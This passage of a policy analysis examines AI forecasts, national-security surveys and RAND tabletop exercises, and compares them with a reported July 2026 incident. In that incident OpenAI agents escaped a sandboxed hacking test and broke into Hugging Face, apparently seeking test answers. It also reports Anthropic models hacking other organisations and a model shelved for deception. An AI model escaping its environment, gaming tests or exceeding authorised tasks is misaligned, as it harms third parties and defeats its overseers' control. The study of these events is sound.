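| What length of software task will AI complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |

On the coding test, an AI model reached the experts' forecast for 2030 almost at once. The third forecast may also turn out too low, since AI had made most of the predicted progress with more than seven months of the year left. In November METR, which measures these task lengths, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. The figures are not directly comparable, because half the time is an easier standard than 80% and METR had introduced new, harder tasks. Still, the median expert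 in the spring had expected AI to take until about 2030 to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time.

All three errors are in the same direction, and the institute had found the same tendency in earlier research on other tests. But these questions are all about technical ability. Many of the panel's other forecasts, such as the share of working hours that AI will assist in 2030, depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and their outcomes are not yet known.

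Experts raised their forecasts of AI's impact between the institute's first survey and its spring 2026 survey. Both asked about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 corresponds to electricity and 9 to the Industrial Revolution, and the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. In the 2026 survey, experts also gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century. The institute defined this as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

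That date is 24 years away, which may be a reason for caution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a large 2023 survey of researchers gave a median of 2047, also 24 years ahead, and that forecasters have long tended to put artificial general intelligence 15 to 25 years in the future. The two surveys use different definitions, but experts may partly be choosing a number of years that feels reasonable.

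### The disputed 23%

One of the panel's best-known results was a misunderstanding. In its first survey, the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant; with moderate progress, it is an effective collaborator; and with rapid progress, it can surpass the best people at most things, from writing prize-winning novels to inventing cancer treatments. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, and contrasted this with the bolder predictions of AI company leaders.

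The institute had actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description in December 2030 as the best match for the progress made by then. An expert could answer 23% for "rapid" while believing either that rapid progress is impossible or that it has a one-in-four chance. One expert might be sure that progress will be moderate and see no chance that most panelists will choose "rapid", but expect 23% of them to do so because people judge such things differently. Another might see a 25% chance of progress so dramatic that 92% of panelists will call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. His expected share is also 23% (0.25 × 92%).

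Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, objected. According to a comment on the forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute quickly accepted that it should have said the rapid scenario was only the best match of the three. It later corrected the larger error too. According to the revised sentence, quoted in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

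The wording "best match" matters because each description bundles many abilities. In the rapid world, AI can also repair the plumbing in any home. If AI in 2030 proves great theorems but cannot wash dishes reliably, a panelist will have to decide which matters more. Even in the slow world, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, so a vote for "slow" would not mean AI had stagnated.

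The institute's newer question about artificial general intelligence also depends on the panel's opinion, but it avoids this problem. The institute asks for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree that such AI exists. That is a single event that either happens or doesn't, so the answer is a probability.

### What national security practitioners said

The forecasters on the panel mostly watch governments from outside. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people closer to the decisions, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. It covered 111 American practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals and former senior National Security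 Council officials.

Of the respondents, 63% thought that AI resembling artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2032, while the expert panel's median estimate was 2050. Part of the difference may come from the panel's demanding definition, which also requires a majority of panelists to agree that the threshold has been passed. Part may also come from who chose to answer each survey.

The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Of those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. Asked about weaknesses in the country's defences against AI threats, 59% named slow responses and 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks.

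The second weakness was visible in June, when the government used export controls, a tool for regulating foreign trade, to deal with a domestic company's AI models. The directive came in the middle of the survey, so comparing answers from before and after it might show whether the episode changed opinions, although with 111 people the comparison could detect only a large shift.

The researchers recruited participants through their professional networks and suggestions from respondents. They invited 350 people and offered $150 for a completed survey. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, supported the project. A larger sample does not correct for an unrepresentative mix of respondents, although Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner describe the sample size as a protection against bias in the foreword.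 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who see AI as an important policy issue may be overrepresented.

Nonresponse matters more for some answers than for others. In the survey, 56% of respondents favoured a ban on AI killing without human authorisation. If only 40% of the 239 people who did not answer agreed, support among everyone invited would be 45%, short of a majority. Among respondents, 96% said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the same assumption about those who did not answer, support would still be 58%.

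One account of the results also overstated them. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Mariami Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape human control within ten years. But the median estimate was 33%, so half of them thought the chance was one in three or lower.

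Later government decisions can test some of these answers, particularly those on what AI should never do. The answer on nuclear weapons fits what has happened since. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it left out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. But American policy already kept AI out of launch decisions, so anyone could have predicted this without a survey.

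Autonomous weapons will be a harder test of whether the survey predicts policy. In it, 56% opposed killing without human authorisation and 70% wanted a ban on autonomous military action. The government seems to be moving the other way. In June a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and to bring in advanced AI models faster. The Pentagon's AI strategy, published in January, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If the new policy loosens human control, the majority view will have been a poor guide to what the government does, even if every respondent was sincere.

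The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic already suggests as much. Their contract talks broke down in early 2026 over Anthropic's wish to restrict autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. A few months later, 52% of the practitioners supported a ban on AI in mass surveillance. Almost half of the practitioners with government experience had worked at the Defense Department, but that does not give them control of its policy.

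Some of the forecasts will be hard to test. Just after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Whether that counts as AI operating outside human control depends on how long an episode must last and how much harm it must cause, and respondents may have imagined anything from a brief escape to a permanent loss of control.

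### What AI companies said they would do

Leading AI companies have published conditional commitments of the form "if our model can do X, we will do Y", where Y might be stronger security or a delayed release. These resemble answers to a vignette, except that companies make them publicly and critics can hold them to their word. OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Giving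 up a planned release is better evidence than a promise, but OpenAI set the standards, ran the tests and judged the results itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have made the same choice if the failure had been less serious or a rival had been about to overtake it. The public is also much more likely to hear about a model that a company shelves than about a threshold it quietly relaxes.

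## What tabletop exercises on AI crises showed, and how real incidents compare

Unlike OpenAI, which shelved a model of its own, governments have to plan for AI crises that other people cause. Some rehearse with tabletop exercises, which are short facilitated discussions where participants play decision-makers facing a scripted crisis. RAND, an American research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations of crises involving advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

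### How a "Day After" exercise works

RAND developed the "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation, then used it to explore attacks on computer networks (RAND, *Strategic Information Warfare*). *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version, in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours without preparing. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

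An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. The players question the expert, discuss options their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a response to the president. Then the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first answers.

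RAND's analysts compare notes from several runs of the same scenario. They look for the judgments that players' decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans players thought someone should have written beforehand. They also include points that players only implied, so the findings are partly RAND's interpretation.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so players' first decisions don't change the second turn, as they would in a wargame. This means a scenario can be repeated far more often than most wargames. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours (Girven). At two hours per run, that is about 13 players each time.

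### What players recommended

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack hijacks vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The government does not know who is responsible until a week later, when it learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. Four groups played the scenario in 2025.

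Players' recommendations depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese moves, for instance against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought the two responses were incompatible, so they asked for a way to trace attacks quickly. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to strike back at the AI, but nobody was sure how. Ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

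The exercise's design partly explains this result. The script withheld the attacker's identity, and players were invited to discuss it, so they were bound to treat it as important. Their view that the responses were incompatible is more informative, as is their finding that some measures, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, were worth taking whoever was to blame.

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same group. The other 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere, so most of the evidence comes from people who study such decisions rather than people who have made them.

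Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report six runs of an exercise about a different crisis. China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has already achieved it and asks the government for direct support. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data.

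Players disagreed about how far to go. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or slow China's. Those more worried about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought that whoever built such AI first would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.

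Using these results in a forecast would require knowing what the officials in office believe. Even then, the exercise cannot show that a belief causes a recommendation, because players held their beliefs before they arrived. For example, a player who already distrusted China might both expect a lasting advantage and favour aggression.

In the largest published set of exercises, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic while governments and armed groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs with 119 participants, who gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

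### Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND's European branch ran the same kind of exercise with people closer to real decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over the first company.

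The officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They could not assess the model independently, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They needed other countries' help, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. They therefore asked for thresholds agreed in advance, technical staff who could evaluate AI models independently, and international arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

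Most of these officials would probably have said on a questionnaire that they needed a threshold. The exercise added evidence that they lost time without one. However, the script limited the information they received, and real governments might have other sources, such as their intelligence agencies.

### Four years of Intelligence Rising

Players in Intelligence Rising act as governments and technology companies racing to develop AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent interviewer asked the three senior facilitators what they had seen.

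They recalled that companies usually raced one another, stressing safety to governments but often neglecting it internally. Players commonly stole AI models or technical secrets. Governments made policy slowly and tended to react to events. Rival blocs formed along national lines, and the losing side often turned to military action to stop the winner from using its AI. Cooperation usually required governments to intervene, and players often deceived one another even after reaching agreements.

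This evidence is weaker than 43 games might suggest. Three people who helped run the game reported the patterns from memory, using words such as "often" and "generally" instead of counts. The game also starts from conditions that resemble a race and is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that players raced and things went badly.

The facilitators also noticed a problem with using players as substitutes for politicians. Even Americans found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. A player's own politics may therefore influence what a fictional president does.

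### Preparedness and prediction

Girven writes, "The goal is not prediction but preparedness." Smith and colleagues reason that the effects of artificial general intelligence are too large and uncertain for the US government to handle mainly through laws passed in advance, so policy will probably develop in response to crises. Governments can still work out beforehand what information, tools and plans they would need, just as a school holds fire drills without predicting when or where a fire will start.

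This is a good answer to the objection that the imagined events, such as a robot attack on Los Angeles, have not happened. But a fire drill is useful only if people later leave by the exits they practised using, so it still depends on a prediction about their behaviour. Recommendations drawn from the exercises also assume that real officials would face similar options and reason in similar ways.

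Suppose a government can spend $50 million on a unit that traces AI-enabled cyberattacks. It puts the chance of a major attack at 10% and thinks quick tracing would prevent $2 billion of damage if leaders wait for the answer before they respond. The unit is worth $200 million if leaders are certain to wait, but only $40 million, less than it costs, if they would wait one time in five. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to know who was responsible before choosing a response, but a real president facing 26 deaths and a furious public might not wait.

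Other recommendations depend less on how officials would behave. Backup systems for hospitals and water supplies would be useful no matter whom the president blamed for an attack. The preparedness defence works best for measures like these and for cheap ones, such as a way for American and Chinese officials to contact each other about a rogue AI, which the players also requested.

Players also don't have to pay for what they request. The four Robot Insurgency groups together listed seven capabilities and five plans, and nobody had to choose among them. The 1993 panel on contingent valuation had the same worry about survey respondents. Smith and colleagues intend to give some future players the tools that earlier players asked for and see whether they help. That would show whether a tool changes decisions in the game. Asking players to choose three items from the list would be simpler and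 would at least reveal their priorities.

RAND sometimes makes a stronger claim for its games. Its page on the series describes them as tools to anticipate risks and test strategies. But a strategy can succeed in a game and fail in reality if the players behave differently from the officials who would carry it out.

### Who knew what in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking abilities when the AI agents got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

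Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July. In its 16 July notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents that had reached some internal data and credentials. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. It did not learn whose agents they were until the following week, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

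OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in late August, gives the dates of the company's discovery. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and on 20 July it connected that activity with Hugging Face. It notified Hugging Face and made its involvement public on 21 July. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant.

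Outsiders had only a partial account until late August. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but gave no date. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, urged Congress to ask whether OpenAI had identified the breach before or after Hugging Face did. Axios's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that people familiar with the investigation had told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone notified the FBI. OpenAI's August timeline also put its discovery after Hugging Face's, and dated the alert three days after Hugging Face's public notice.

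The incident was also much bigger than early accounts of one or two agents had suggested. The research group METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)). METR published this on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's first statement. Its three investigators had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, mostly studying one week of activity, and OpenAI could redact their findings. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

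On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of METR's three investigators, thinks companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than incidents that stay within their own systems. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, cites his view as a reason to think the public may have seen only a small part of the problem (CNAS, 2026).

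### What governments did

The first official reaction in Washington was quick but limited. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026)). Within days, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed a "kill switch" bill that would also have independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department examine AI companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu).

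These early reports mention no government order like the export controls that cybersecurity concerns about Anthropic's models prompted in June, even though this incident involved an actual break-in. One possible reason is that OpenAI described the model mainly responsible as a research prototype that it never meant to release and had already deactivated.

California already had a law on the safety of advanced AI, but it did not cover the incident. The governor had vetoed a broader bill and signed a narrower one, which Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both, now considers a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

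The timing was awkward in Europe because the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, could only engage informally with developers of general-purpose models until 2 August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that from then on it could demand documents. It could also request access to models and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover. The unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web, and Fortune reported that the Commission was adding 38 to the AI Office.

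OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but lawyers and commentators disagreed about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that companies had a duty to report this incident but may have none to report future ones. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report even this one. OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident that became known later, and the EU AI Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

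On 14 October, 12 weeks after OpenAI's first statement, Euronews revealed that the AI Office was looking into both companies (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The office had sent them requests for information after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the Commission was ready to take all the steps needed to make companies follow the Act, but some lawyers doubted that the Act covers such cases (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

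### The exercises beside the incident

RAND published its report on Robot Insurgency nine months before the incident and its European report on 1 July, so the incident could not have influenced either report. The table compares the main features of these exercises with what happened.

| Feature of the exercises | Did it appear in the July incident? |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the cause | Yes. The public did not know whose agents they were until five days after Hugging Face's notice. |
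| Reliance on the developer's account | Yes. The first outside review came five weeks after OpenAI's statement. |
| Missing thresholds for action | Partly. It was unclear which incidents companies had to report. |
| Official action slower than events | Yes. The EU's requests became public after 12 weeks. |
| Deaths, or damage to power and water supplies | No |
| A choice between confronting China and cooperating with it | No |
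| A freely downloadable model as the threat | No. One helped Hugging Face to investigate. |

Some of the parallels are weaker than they appear. The European officials lacked a threshold for declaring a national crisis, while the gap in July concerned companies' legal duty to report. A government might have a clear rule for declaring a crisis without requiring companies to report. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted the government to be able to trace attacks, possibly with help from AI companies. In July, OpenAI recognised its own agents and said so. If it had kept quiet, a government tracing unit might have mattered a lot.

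The last row of the table shows how a script can mislead. In the European exercise, a downloadable model made the crisis harder to control. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then turned to GLM, a Chinese model that anyone can download. If officials had restricted such models because of the exercise, they might have made the defenders' work harder.

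The exercises also had different decision-makers from the real events. The European players acted as national cabinets, but the main European response came from the Commission in Brussels. RAND's American players advised the president within two hours, while Congress, a state government and the companies played large parts in the real aftermath. On 21 July, the day of OpenAI's statement, members of two House committees were taking part in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an exercise in which an AI agent played Beijing. It was set in the summer of 2027 and dealt with Chinese hacking, while the real incident began in an American company's own test.

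The recommendations held up better than the scenarios. Six days after OpenAI's statement, CNAS called for better information flows and more government capacity to evaluate AI, much as the European officials had. This supports the claim that exercises can identify useful preparations. But AI policy specialists had made similar proposals for years, and many of them write scenarios or take part in them, so the agreement may show only that the same ideas circulate among the same people.

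One incident, especially one this mild, cannot show how often exercises predict real decisions correctly. Nobody died, and the intruders took a limited amount of data, so no president had to choose between war and cooperation. No real incident has tested how officials would behave in a crisis as grave as the one in Robot Insurgency.

Matches between exercises and real incidents are also easy to find after the event. RAND's players raised seven key issues and requested seven capabilities and five plans, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising listed 12 recurring patterns. If each of these 31 findings had a 10% chance of fitting any given incident by luck, about three would fit. Uncertainty about the cause, for example, would fit almost any cyberattack.

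The organisers would have had to write down in advance what they expected officials to do, and how quickly. The report on the European exercises came out 15 days before Hugging Face's notice, but it covered what governments should prepare. It did not estimate, for example, how many weeks a regulator would take to demand documents from a company whose model had caused harm. Such an estimate could have been checked by October.

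## How to turn scenario answers into a forecast

A survey about an imagined case gives an adviser the share of respondents who chose each answer, but a minister usually wants the probability of a real event. To turn that share into a probability, the adviser has to estimate several things the survey did not measure.

### A worked forecast

In the invented survey about the bank's payments, 70% of the officials who read that a journalist had uncovered the incident said they would suspend the model. Suppose a similar incident has just happened, and an adviser wants to know how likely the government is to suspend the model within a month. The figures below are also invented.

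Those who decide must first understand the incident as the survey described it. They may spend the first weeks blaming hackers or the bank's own staff, so the adviser gives this a probability of 0.5. If they do understand it that way, suspension must be legally possible and must reach them as an option. The ministry's lawyers may find that it has no such power, or a junior official may drop the idea from the briefing. The adviser puts this at 0.6. Finally, the deciders must act as most officials said they would, which gets 0.7. The chance of all three is

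0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The last figure is for the group's decision and matches the 70% of individuals in the survey only by coincidence. For a committee of five that had to be unanimous, it would be 0.17.

The government might also suspend the model by a route the survey didn't ask about, as the US government did in June 2026 when it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. The adviser gives this a 0.1 chance in the remaining 79% of cases, so the total is

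0.21 + 0.79 × 0.1 = 0.289, or about 29%.

Leaving out the other routes would make the forecast too low, and the error would grow with each step the adviser adds. Five steps with a probability of 0.8 each have a combined probability of only 0.33. Another adviser might choose different steps, perhaps starting with whether the minister faces an election. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that people who disagree about a forecast often break the problem up differently. Comparing the advisers' steps may then be more useful than comparing their final forecasts.

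### Which figure matters most

The table shows how the forecast changes when the adviser changes one figure and keeps the others.

| Figure | Estimate | Forecast if 0.1 lower | Forecast if 0.1 higher | Forecast if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders understand the incident as described | 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 48% |
| Suspension is legal and reaches them | 0.6 | 26% | 32% | 42% |
| They act as officials said | 0.7 | 26% | 32% | 37% |
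| Suspension by another route | 0.1 | 21% | 37% | – |

Changing the chance of another route by 0.1 moves the forecast by 8 points, about twice as much as the same change in any other figure. The survey provides no information about that chance.

The survey helps estimate only whether deciders would act as officials said. The forecast would be 37% if they certainly would and 10% if they certainly would not, so even a perfect survey could move it only within that range. The 15-point effect of self-reporting also shrinks in the forecast. If the company reports the incident itself and the adviser lowers the probability that deciders would act as officials said from 0.7 to 0.55, the forecast falls from 29% to 25%.

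News about the other steps can matter more. If the bank announces on the second day that its own staff probably caused the outage, the adviser might cut the first figure from 0.5 to 0.1, and the forecast would fall to 14%.

### Comparing the forecast with past incidents

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. If governments had suspended a model after 3 of 20 comparable incidents, the base rate would be 15%, about half the adviser's forecast. With only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so the forecast might still be right, but the adviser should be able to explain the difference.

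The adviser can work backwards from the 15% total. With a 0.1 chance of another route, the three steps would have to multiply to about 0.06, not 0.21. A difference between the cases could justify the higher figure. For example, the earlier incidents may have affected fewer people, or governments may not yet have had the power to suspend a model. Without such a reason, the adviser should move towards the base rate. A simple average of the base rate and the scenario forecast gives 22%.

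Real base rates for AI incidents are much less informative than this. There was an order on Anthropic's models in June, and early reports mention none after the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the rate is one order in two episodes. But if the adviser counts only incidents in which a model harmed someone outside the company, the June case drops out and the rate is no orders in one episode.

### Why payment studies cannot supply a correction

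A calibration factor from economics can lower or raise the forecast, depending on which answer an adviser applies it to. An adviser who suspects that officials overstate their willingness to act could divide the 70% who said they would suspend the model by Murphy and colleagues' median factor of 1.35, which gives 52%. Dividing the 30% who said they would not suspend it by the same factor gives 22%, which raises support to 78%.

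With payments, it's usually clear which answer is easier to give in a survey, because only paying costs the respondent money. An official may face blame either way, from hospitals that lose a service or from the victims of a second outage, so nobody knows in advance which answer is easier. Most of the payment studies also involved small sums.

Correcting officials' scenario answers would require records of what individual officials said they would do and what they later did. Some records of this kind exist for politicians. *The Strength of Promissory Representation* (Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner, 2009) used smartvote, an online guide that publishes Swiss candidates' positions before elections. It compared members' answers to 34 smartvote questions that later came up in parliament with their votes between 2003 and 2009. In the published version, *Pre-Election Positions and Voting Behaviour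 in Parliament* (Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner, 2010), about 85% of the votes matched the earlier statements. A forecaster who assumed that politicians are not especially eager to keep their promises, which *Keeping Promises* (Fivaz, Louwerse and Schwarz, 2014) mentions as a popular belief, would have underestimated how often these members voted as they had said they would.

Even so, a forecaster can't use an 85% match to correct stated intentions without knowing which way people change their minds. If 70 of 100 members say they will vote yes and 15 of the 100 change their minds, the number of yes votes could be anywhere from 55 to 85. The members had also committed themselves publicly on questions close to the ones they voted on. An official who answers an anonymous survey about a crisis has made no public commitment, and the survey questions are not as close to the decision the official would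 face.

To justify correcting scenario answers, researchers would need many cases in which they could compare a person's answer with that person's real decision, all for the same kind of decision. Even with 100 independent cases, the margin of error on the share of people who change their minds could be 10 percentage points. Five officials who decide together in one crisis are closer to one observation than to five. Researchers would also have to test the correction on decisions they had not used to calculate it.

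### Conditional forecasts

The adviser's 29% is a conditional forecast, the probability of a suspension if an incident has happened. Before any incident, the adviser would also need to estimate how likely one is. If that chance were 20% for the coming year, the chance of an incident followed by a suspension would be about 6%.

The forecasting platform Metaculus lets users make such forecasts in pairs, one assuming the condition holds and one assuming it does not. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion. Users put the chance at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing gained at least 5% of the market, and 44% if it did not. The 12-point difference may not be the effect of Bing's success, because a third factor could drive both events. Similarly, a government might suspend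 models more often after incidents that journalists uncover only because journalists investigate the worst ones. A vignette experiment avoids this problem by assigning versions of a scenario at random.

Conditional forecasts can also show where people disagree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and to give the probability of each scenario. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5% overall, while economists expected 3.5% if progress was rapid. Experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly it would arrive. Two advisers who disagree about the bank could use the same method to learn whether they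 differ over the law or the minister.

### Conditional trees

An adviser with time to investigate only one question needs to know which one would change the forecast most. The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees to find such questions. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with the probability of a distant event and branches at earlier events, with a revised probability of the distant event on each branch.

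The institute measures a question by its value of information, the amount of uncertainty that its answer is expected to remove. It calculates uncertainty as entropy, which for a probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. If *q* is the probability that the answer is yes, *p*₁ is the forecast after a yes and *p*₀ the forecast after a no, then

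value of information = H(*p*) − *q*H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)H(*p*₀).

In the bank example, the forecast of 28.9% has an entropy, H(0.289), of 0.867 bits. If the adviser could learn whether deciders will understand the incident as described, the forecast would become 48% or 10%, with equal probability. The expected entropy would then be 0.734 bits, so learning this would remove 0.134 bits, or 15% of the original uncertainty. Learning whether suspension is legal and will reach the deciders would remove 11%. Learning whether the deciders would act as officials said, the subject of the survey, would remove only 7%.

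The measure also accounts for how likely each answer is. If an event had a 1% chance of happening and would make suspension 95% likely, finding out whether it happens would remove less than 2% of the uncertainty on average, because it probably won't happen.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a much larger question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about earlier events that would change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely some of these events were and how each would change their view. Nine of the 13 interview-based questions compared had a higher value of information than any of the ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from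 the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

The best question, about an AI that causes many deaths and is followed by an ineffective response, removed only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. With so few participants, one person's strong opinion could raise a question's average considerably. The measure also shows how much forecasters expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to.

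Participants often began with probabilities that contradicted each other. The adviser would make the same mistake by giving suspension a 29% chance overall, a new emergency law a 60% chance, and suspension under that law a 60% chance. The last two figures imply a 36% chance that the law passes and a suspension follows, which is higher than the 29% chance of any suspension. McCaslin and colleagues checked for such contradictions and asked people to revise their answers, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether people forecast accurately under conditions like these.

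*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of information with prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Eight AI models each proposed an intermediate question for each of 293 market questions, and the study recorded how far the market price moved when the answer became known. For only three models was this movement significantly larger than at a randomly chosen moment. Newer models may do better.

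Small differences in wording had large effects. For a forecast of whether the loot from the Louvre theft would be returned by the end of the year, one model's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The market moved when police made arrests, four days before the charges, so the first question scored 0.135 and the second 0.002. Dai and colleagues also noticed that one model tended to produce questions about announcements and stated intentions, which seemed to help forecasters less than questions about concrete actions. For the bank, "Will the ministry send the company a formal notice?" is probably a better question than "Will the minister say that suspension is an option?"

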